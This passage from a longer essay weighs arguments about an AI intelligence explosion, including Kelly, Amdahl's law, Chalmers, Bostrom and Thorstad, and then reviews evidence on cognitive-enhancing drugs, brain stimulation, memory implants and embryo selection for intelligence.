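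One step of the scenario has since happened, though not in a few hours. In 2020 Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It could answer the kind of question that had taken a laboratory months of work, but only because it had learned from about 170,000 other protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades.

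In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly added that the cleverest people often aren't the best scientists, and that imagination and persistence matter too. His expectation that humans would supply these is less convincing than his point about data, since a program can supply persistence by repeating an experiment ten thousand times.

### The reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly's first post, argues that clever minds need less data than he supposed. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic balloon flight was in 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about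 168 bits of data.

The balloon is a good example of an idea that people could have had much earlier. But we notice such ideas only after someone has had them, so we can't tell how many more we could find in the data we have now. The portrait is a weaker example, because people who recognised Napoleon had seen him many times before and so were using far more than 168 bits.

The reply also lists ways to speed up the experiments themselves. Researchers can run each one faster, use less material, run many at once and choose the most useful ones first. One robotic system tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If each test takes a week, a chemist testing one compound at a time would need 29 years to do what the robot does in a week.

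Running tests in parallel helps when researchers can list them in advance, but not when each test depends on the result of the last or when a single test is slow. If a drug is supposed to add ten years to people's lives, researchers can't learn in six months whether it does, even with a million volunteers, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

Making experiments smaller also speeds up some more than others. The reply suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall from the tower takes about 3.4 seconds, and a fall from a millionth of that height takes a thousandth of the time, so physicists could do a thousand drops in the time of one. But using a smaller dish doesn't make a cell that divides once a day divide any faster.

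*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, estimating that innovation ran three or four times faster then than before. The estimate somewhat overstates what wartime research achieved, because working radar and the first jet aircraft existed before the war. Even if the estimate is right, a fourfold increase is far smaller than a millionfold one.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows exactly what is at stake between Kelly and his critic. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same reasoning applies to a task that is partly thinking. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of the time, and that thinking speeds up *S* times. A task that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) for everything else and *f*/*S* for the thinking, so:

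speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

A ten-year research project that is half thinking and half laboratory work would therefore still take at least five years, however fast the researchers thought. Thinking ten times faster would provide most of the gain, and a further hundred-thousandfold speed-up would add little. Even with thinking a million times faster, the whole task would run half a million times faster only if all but a millionth of it were thinking, which leaves 32 seconds for everything else in a job that now takes a year.

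Licklider had described the same limit in 1960. He found that a computer could do the tasks that filled 85 per cent of his working time, but not the rest.

The law is arithmetic, so Kelly's critic can't dispute it, but can say that the experiments speed up too. If they speed up *E* times, the formula becomes:

speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*E* + *f*/*S*)

If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time on a task, speeding up thought a millionfold and experiments a hundredfold makes the whole task about a thousand times faster. *S* and *E* are not quite independent, because a mind that thinks a million times faster could spend a subjective century planning an experiment in 53 minutes of outside time, and might then need fewer experiments. Neither Kelly nor *Think Twice* estimated *f* or *E*, and both must vary widely between fields. A mathematician spends nearly all their working time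 thinking, while someone who studies how people age spends much of it waiting.

### Chalmers's argument

Amdahl's law is about how soon a task is finished, and it says nothing about how good the thinking is. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers kept the two questions apart in *The Singularity* (2010), which restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in a form that critics could attack one premise at a time. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for something as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

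1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers set generous time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

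He gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers thought AI+ would follow if they used an extendible method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But he thought emulations on fast hardware could help researchers find an extendible method. His list of extendible methods included machine learning, which produced the leading AI systems of the 2020s,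 so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

Chalmers was less hopeful about altering living brains. He thought enhanced people might find further enhancements and so start an intelligence explosion of their own, but that the speed and perhaps the design of any biological core they kept would hold them back. He therefore saw brain enhancement as "at best a first stage".

### The proportionality thesis

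The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. A machine a hundred times as intelligent as the first would arrive after 49 generations. But if the percentage gain halves with each generation, the machines' intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above that of the first. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

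He defended the thesis briefly, arguing that a 10 per cent increase in intellectual ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he said that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

The argument applies to any ability that helps create systems with more of that same ability, as programming ability might, so it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. But people care about such an explosion only if other abilities grow along with it. Kelly's objection applies here, because machines might become extremely good at programming while medical research, which has to wait for patients, improved much more slowly.

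Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his article, and was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Two kinds of explosion

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors speed up their own designers, as in Yudkowsky's doubling series. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described such a process in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers also stipulated that speeding up a mind doesn't by itself make it more intelligent.

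He thought increases in speed and intelligence would work well together. If each generation of designers needs two subjective years to build machines that are twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every limit within four years. But after twenty generations, the machines would be a million times as fast and only 6.7 times as intelligent. By the time they were a hundred times as intelligent, they would have to be hundreds of trillions of times as fast, which physics may not allow.

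That limit would add little time. If speed stopped rising after thirty generations, at about a billion times the original, the remaining nineteen would take about a second of outside time.

A fixed delay matters much more, as it did in Yudkowsky's series. If building and testing each generation takes six months, 49 generations take more than 24 years. That is too slow for an explosion within days, but still within Chalmers's "decades". Kelly's objection therefore succeeds against the scenario he was answering, but not against most of Chalmers's argument.

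### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the source of the usual comparison between neurons and processors, distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly surpass human minds. These lead to different predictions about what faster or better-connected brains could do.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. It should be best at work with many steps that must be done in order, such as a long proof. Amdahl's law limits the speedup whenever the work involves waiting for something outside the mind.

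A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. It does well on problems that people can divide up, such as building a space shuttle. Better communication should help it most, because members of large groups spend so much time keeping one another informed. Amdahl's law also applies here, so a team that spends 30 per cent of its time exchanging information would do 1.43 times as much work if communication were instant. The larger benefit would come from teams that are too big to organise today.

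A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent, roughly as humans are compared with other animals. Neither faster neurons nor higher-bandwidth communication would produce one directly. Bostrom thought it could solve problems that speed and collective superintelligences practically could not. But he also thought any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so a fast copy of a human brain might need only a few inventions to produce a quality superintelligence.

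*Think Twice* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's list of machine advantages, which shows how software could become superintelligent in each of these ways. Software can move to faster hardware. People can also copy it, so if one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it, whereas a course improves only the worker who takes it. Copies with shared goals would avoid the quarrels that slow human committees. Programmers can edit software, which might improve its quality as well as its speed.

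According to the same list, speed may itself bring new kinds of thought. A much faster mind could fly an aircraft or catch a falling cup using methods that need more than the hundred or so successive steps a brain can perform in a second. But people already carry out long sequences of steps when they have time and paper, so greater speed mostly extends what a mind can do before a deadline.

### The fast-thinking dog

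Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, reused Vinge's example of a sped-up dog in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016). He argued that a dog that thinks faster is still a dog and is unlikely to play chess. In his view, intelligence requires more than thinking quickly or for a long time, so faster computers will not necessarily be more intelligent.

This is a good objection to inferring intelligence directly from processor speed, as Kurzweil came close to doing. It applies to a fast human mind only if people also lack something that more time cannot supply.

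A patient person with enough paper can carry out any procedure a computer can, one step at a time, which no dog can do. In principle, a person could work through the program of a mind far more intelligent than any human one, but it would be hopelessly slow. At Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second for a brain, even someone who thought a million times faster than normal and did one step per subjective second would need about three years to produce one second of the other mind's thought. That person might not understand any of it, either. It would be far more sensible to write the program and let a computer run it.

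The history of mathematics is a fairer test, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. At a million times human speed, those 358 years would last about three hours. But Wiles relied on ideas that many mathematicians had developed over generations. A fast mind working alone from 1637 might have repeated the same failed attempts, like Vinge's tape loop. A fast community whose new members learned from the old ones and disagreed with them would have had a much better chance.

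The dog example therefore gives some reason to doubt the idea of a lone genius on fast hardware, but little reason to doubt the idea of a fast society of human-level minds. Physical experiments would slow even that society down. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, after building instruments several kilometres long.

### Thorstad against sustained growth

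David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, was willing to assume that AI might approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputed the claim that self-improving machines will then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compared this growth in intelligence with population growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

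Thorstad argues mainly that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Transistor counts kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

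He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow down the whole process. He borrows this reasoning, which is the same as in Amdahl's law, from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and engineers can't make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

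Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains.

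He then turns to the two philosophical defences. Turing's computer is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate for many generations. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Bostrom had proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each further gain takes. If machines do the designing, effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, and the result depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

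| Recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Steady and linear |

Bostrom's fastest model assumes the falling case, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. He based that assumption on computers' long record of doubling in power, which he supposed took roughly constant effort from designers. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, and that computing power isn't the same as intelligence.

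### How strong the evidence is

The eighteenfold rise in research effort is small compared with the growth in transistor counts it produced. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Yudkowsky and Hanson lacked this measurement in 1996. In Yudkowsky's series, that increase would delay infinite speed from four years to about 4.7, but would not prevent it.

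Diminishing returns of this size stop the acceleration only if each doubling of hardware makes the artificial researchers less than 14 per cent faster. Thorstad's argument about chips therefore depends heavily on his other points, especially that hardware gains bring much smaller gains in ability and that factories take time to build. The returns could also get worse as transistors approach the size of atoms. The decline in drug discovery was far steeper, although stricter safety rules probably account for some of it.

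Thorstad's evidence that abilities grow only linearly is mixed. Chess and Go ratings use a scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already noted that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad better. Small errors in measurement grow so quickly that detailed forecasts more than about two weeks ahead may be impossible, however intelligent the forecaster.

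Thorstad (2022), the working paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible", but by 2024 Thorstad had softened this slightly to "undersupported". The later wording is easier to defend because his evidence is better at showing that advocates haven't proved their case than at showing that they are wrong.

### Replies and new models

Some defenders have answered with a more modest hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity* defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This version does not require infinite growth or machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change AI systems' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

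*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise finds the evidence mixed. According to the report, the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough to support accelerating growth. It cites an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill of a better than even chance that AI will bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade. By Amdahl's law, such a tenfold speed-up is possible even if a tenth of the work never gets faster, so people who accept everything Kelly said about experiments could still expect it.

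Better software avoids some of Thorstad's bottlenecks, because nobody has to build a factory to use it. But AI researchers still have to test new ideas by training systems, and with a fixed supply of chips, thinking faster doesn't shorten the training. They also have to find out whether the new system is better than the old one, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulty of such evaluation among the critics' objections to self-improvement.

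Economic models reduce the dispute over software to one number, a measure of the returns to research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs only if this number is above 1. If it is 1.2, each additional per cent of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2 per cent, so progress keeps accelerating. If it is 0.8, the growth rate falls, and if it is exactly 1, the growth rate settles at a constant level. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) makes the same point without equations, arguing that the outcome depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks multiply faster.

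According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth becomes a singularity in the mathematical sense when the times between generations add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to an infinite one. Any fixed delay per generation breaks the first condition. But both conditions can hold even when ability grows little over many generations. Suppose the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds 1/*n* to ability. Ability becomes infinite after about 100 units of time, but the first million generations add only about 14. Whether growth reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to whether it would change the world.

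### What each side has to assume

Amdahl's law and the theorem about generations are mathematics, so both sides can use them. The disagreement is over what to put into them.

| Premise | Who needs it | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the work is thinking, or experiments speed up enormously too | Anyone who expects progress to be a million times faster | Yes, one field at a time |
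| Experiments take much of the time and nobody can shorten them much | Kelly | Yes, one field at a time |
| Greater intelligence brings proportionately greater design ability for dozens of generations | Chalmers | Only partly, since early generations may not resemble later ones |
| Returns fall steeply enough to stop growth before machines far surpass people | Anyone who claims that there will be no explosion | Only partly, for the same reason |
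| Greater speed alone is not greater intelligence | Chalmers and Walsh | No, it depends on what "intelligence" means |

Thorstad does not need the fourth premise if he claims only that the case for an explosion is unproven. He relies instead on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that machines will soon exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, but it is a weaker objection to a tenfold speed-up in research, which is a much less extraordinary claim.

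## Drugs, stimulation and genes, 2000 to 2026

Anyone who proposes to improve a healthy brain has to explain why evolution has not already done so. Bostrom and Sandberg called this the evolutionary optimality challenge in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). Suppose a pill seems to improve memory without any drawback. A mutation with the same effect should have spread long ago, so either the pill has a hidden drawback or evolution missed the improvement. AI designers can ignore this problem, since computers did not evolve.

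Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg thought an enhancer could give three kinds of answer:

1. Conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A hungrier brain was dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could now feed one easily.
2. People want different things from what evolution favours. Natural selection rewards surviving descendants, while people also value mathematics and music, and many use contraceptives.
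3. Evolution could not get there. It has no goal in mind, while engineers can start from one and work backwards with tools that evolution never had. Bostrom and Sandberg advised caution with this answer, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do.

Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, passes the test fairly well. A drug that improves concentration but reduces wider awareness would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers, who needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision. It may suit modern life, in which a student in a library needs to ignore their surroundings.

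The case for modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake, is weaker. Plentiful food makes sleep less necessary for saving energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) concluded that without knowing what people lose by sleeping less, nobody can be confident that modafinil meets the challenge. The method can suggest where to expect hidden drawbacks, but only trials can show whether a drug works.

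### Too much focus

Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* took up the question of why we aren't smarter already, which the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig posed in 2011. They answered that mental abilities involve trade-offs, some within a single task and others between tasks.

Concentration is an example of a trade-off within a task. Suppose someone is searching for ideas, and an approach yields 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) units of progress after *t* seconds, so most of the progress comes early. Switching to a new approach takes five seconds. Someone who switches after one second makes 0.075 units of progress per second, counting the switching time. Switching after about 2.9 seconds is best and gives 0.104, while switching after ten seconds gives only 0.066. A drug that lengthens concentration would help the person who switches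 after one second and harm the other two.

Other trade-offs are between abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with an apparently limitless memory who found faces hard to remember, because every change of expression made a face look different to him.

These examples count against the idea that more of any mental ability is always better, but they don't show that every gain must bring an equal loss. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu reviewed the evidence on intelligence tests and wrote that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at the others too. If every ability came at the expense of another, the opposite pattern would be common.

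### What the drugs do

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies in which people who had slept normally took a drug or a placebo before mental tests. They measured each effect as the difference between the drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

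| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None detected | None |

An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and 0.21 to the 58th. Other reviews roughly agree. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) put modafinil's effect at 0.10 across 19 trials and found no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), which covered 1,409 people in 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, also found small gains.

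Most of these tests are short and simple, so their results may not apply to harder work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The obvious method of starting with the items worth most per kilogram can fail. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the choices are one item of 6 kilograms worth $9 and two of 5 kilograms worth $7 each. The first item is worth most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for another. The other two fit together and are worth $14.

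Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in varying order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. At each session they tried eight problems twice.

Participants worked harder when they took the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer per attempt on methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine, and they moved six or seven more items in or out of the bag. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been chance. But participants were no more likely to find the best solution, and the value of their solutions fell slightly. The value they gained per move fell about as much as it would have if the problems had been 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4.

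The reason seems to be that people chose less systematically. On the drugs, the first full bag they packed shared fewer items with the best solution than on the placebo. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. This fits the idea that some people already have about the right amount of focus. However, the experiment tested single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and regular users might learn to adjust.

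A newer trial came closer to what students do. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 university students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took an exam on them a day later. The average score out of 72 was 39.4 for students who took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, 40.9 for those who took it before the exam, and 37.8 for those who took only placebos. The differences were not statistically significant.

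The title claims more than the trial can support. Researchers would need about 350 people per group to detect an effect of 0.21 reliably, and these groups had about 25. Scores were slightly higher on the drug, so a modest benefit is possible. One set of results also mistakenly lists 27 passes and failures for a group of 26. Even so, the trial gives students little reason to expect a large improvement from a drug that can raise heart rate and blood pressure.

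Modafinil is more clearly useful to people who are short of sleep. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* tested 11 military student pilots during 24 hours without sleep. At 2 and 4 a.m. they were more alert on modafinil than on a placebo. The drug was partly making up for lost sleep, which is easier than making a rested brain work better.

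### Currents and memory implants

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make the brain cells beneath more excitable. Anyone can buy a device or build one at home. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh. Stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn a new set of number symbols but made them use what they had learned less automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. A designer would therefore have to decide which ability matters more, and the answer could change once a person had finished learning.

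In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues in the United States reported testing a memory prosthesis that stimulates the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that is essential for forming memories. The patients already had electrodes there because doctors were looking for the source of their epilepsy. The researchers recorded firing patterns while each patient did a memory task and used a program to identify which patterns went with successful recall. They then stimulated the hippocampus with the patient's own successful patterns. Memory scores rose by roughly 35 per cent.

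This effect is much larger than any drug has produced, but the comparison is unfair because epilepsy often damages memory, so these patients probably had more room to improve than healthy people do. Bostrom and Sandberg pointed out that it is generally easier to repair a broken system than to improve one that works. The implant helped patients store what they were already seeing, but it could not add new knowledge, which Moravec and Kurzweil hoped machines would one day do.

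### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods would change how a brain develops. Good had hoped that specially bred people might one day overcome the limits of machines. Embryo selection is faster and less coercive than the methods available to him. Fertility doctors often create several embryos. A laboratory can read DNA from a few cells of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Parents who want a more intelligent child can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

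If embryos vary in the usual bell-shaped way, the expected gain in IQ is:

gain = 15 × *r* × *z* ÷ √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in points, *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ in the population, and *z* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. The value of *z* is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula divides by √2 because only about half of the relevant genetic variation occurs between children of the same parents.

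| Share of IQ variation the score explains (*r*²) | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The bottom row matches the estimates that Carl Shulman and Bostrom published in 2014 for a future in which geneticists understand most of the variants involved. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the scores that existed then and expected a gain of about 2.5 points. The formula gives that result for five embryos and a score that explains 4 per cent of the variation. Both papers' estimates therefore fit the same formula, but they differ because they assume different numbers of embryos and scores of different quality.

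Each additional embryo adds less to the gain, so choosing from a hundred instead of ten multiplies it by only 1.6, and few women could produce a hundred embryos. Shulman and Bostrom also considered selecting over several generations in the laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos. They thought ten rounds might add as many as 130 points. Biologists have bred live mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but errors that built up over ten human generations might not show until a child was born.

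Companies have been more optimistic about ordinary embryo selection. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was telling prospective parents that they could gain more than six IQ points. Nucleus Genomics and Herasight entered the market openly in 2025. A genetic score would have to explain about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ to produce a six-point gain from ten embryos, and about 24 per cent to produce the same gain from five.

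A score of 14 per cent is not absurd, but it has to predict differences between siblings. Many of these scores are based partly on data on how long people stayed in education, which also reflect the advantages that educated parents give their children. All of a couple's embryos would share those advantages, so the scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. They also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, most of whom were European.

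Parents could not easily tell whether they had received the gain they paid for. By Hsu's figures, the IQs of siblings raised together have a correlation of 0.47, which implies an average difference of about 12 points, so a gain of three or four points would not be noticeable in any one child. Karavani's group checked height in large families with grown-up children and found that the child with the highest polygenic score for height was usually not the tallest. The European Society of Human Genetics has called embryo selection by polygenic score unproven and unethical, even for avoiding disease.

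### A hundred standard deviations

Hsu thinks much larger gains are possible. His argument has three steps:

1. About 10,000 genetic variants influence intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and their effects mostly add up.
2. If *N* variants add up like coin tosses, one standard deviation of ability corresponds to roughly √*N* extra favourable variants, or 100 when *N* is 10,000.
3. A person with all 10,000 would therefore be about 100 standard deviations above average.

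Hsu guesses that von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average, with some 600 extra favourable variants. Nobody has come close to the maximum because the chance of inheriting thousands of favourable variants together is practically zero. In an essay for the science magazine Nautilus, Hsu equated 100 standard deviations with an IQ of over 1,000 and predicted that parents would probably begin editing embryos for intelligence by 2050.

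His best evidence comes from farming. Breeders selected maize for oil content for more than a hundred generations, and the high-oil and low-oil strains ended up 32 of the original population's standard deviations apart. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and modern hens lay almost one a day.

Hsu's own numbers imply a smaller maximum gain. He thinks most of the variants are harmful and fairly rare, and in his example each has a frequency of 10 per cent. An average person would then carry 1,000 of the 10,000, and one standard deviation would be about 30 variants. Removing all 1,000 would gain about 33 standard deviations. At a frequency of 20 per cent, the gain would be about 50. Both gains are still enormous, but they are much smaller than Hsu's figure of 100, which leaves out variant frequency for simplicity. His estimate of 10,000 variants is also rough, because the signal he measured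 was smaller than the noise in his data.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up. Hsu gives a good reason why they nearly do among people alive today: most harmful variants are rare, so two that interact seldom occur in the same person. But geneticists have measured these effects only in people within a few standard deviations of the average, and the pattern may not hold far beyond that range.

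The animals also show what can go wrong. Hens that lay an egg a day use so much calcium for the shells that they often break bones. A maize plant full of oil is useful to a farmer, who can protect it from the competition a wild plant would face. A brain has to do many things at once, and a change that raises test scores might harm sleep or mental health. But the evolutionary challenge is less of a problem for Hsu if most of the variants are slightly harmful mutations, which evolution may have failed to remove only because selection against each one is weak and new ones keep appearing.

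An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning. Test designers assign IQs by comparing people with one another, and an IQ of 190 already corresponds to about one person in a billion. Researchers cannot find out what someone with an IQ of 500 could do, because there are no such people to test.

Editing would require changing hundreds or thousands of places in an embryo's DNA without causing other damage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to edit a single gene, and his evidence suggested that not all their cells carried the same changes. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause the differences, since many in a polygenic score only tend to be inherited with the ones that do.

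In 2014 Hsu predicted that geneticists would be able to predict both height and intelligence from DNA within ten years, once they had data from about a million people. He was largely right about height. By 2022, a study of 5.4 million people accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Progress on mental traits was slower, and a study of 3 million people that year explained only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in educational attainment.

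Improvements in living conditions have had a larger effect than any embryo selection now on sale. Hsu notes that raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by the equivalent of 30 points over about a century, which he attributes mainly to better schooling, nutrition and a more stimulating environment. That is more than the formula gives for choosing the best of a hundred embryos using a very good genetic score. The gains were uneven across skills, though, and rich countries cannot repeat the move from six years of schooling to twelve.

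### Speed of thought

The physicist Enrico Fermi once told a former student that von Neumann could think faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi could think faster than the student. So people do seem to differ in how fast they think. But von Neumann's neurons presumably fired at about the same rate as anyone else's, and he probably reached answers sooner because he needed fewer steps or remembered more of them. A genetic method that produced more people like him would make thinking faster in that sense, without speeding up the brain's components.

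The drugs have had only slight effects on speed. The clearest measurement is for caffeine. *Caffeine and taurine*, a review of trials, includes one in which 24 students took 200 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo and then pressed one of several buttons in response to a signal. They responded in 391 milliseconds on caffeine and 409 on the placebo. When there was only one possible response, the times were 158 and 160 milliseconds, so the gain may have come from choosing faster rather than moving faster. The speed-up factor was about 1.05, which would shorten a year's thought to 349 days if it applied to all thinking.

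Sambeth and colleagues cite earlier work in which methylphenidate also sped up performance on simple laboratory tests, but they found no sign that this carried over to the exam. Roberts and colleagues summarise an earlier review, which found that stimulants made people slightly more accurate on tests of processing speed but did not shorten their planning time. Bowman and colleagues could not establish whether people made their moves faster on the knapsack problems.

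*Cognitive and Mood Effects of a Soluble Mango Leaf Extract (Zynamite® S)* reports larger gains from a commercial plant extract. On a test in which people quickly match symbols to digits, the effect sizes were 0.40 after three hours and 0.57 after five. The test partly measures how fast people move their eyes and hands. The effects are also several times larger than modafinil's average and need independent confirmation, since small trials of new products often overestimate effects.

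No drug, electrical stimulation or genetic method has yet made healthy people solve hard problems several times faster, let alone a million times faster. This is to be expected, because these methods leave the brain with the same cells and fibres, and signals between distant areas still take tens of milliseconds.

### Smarter people to make AI safe

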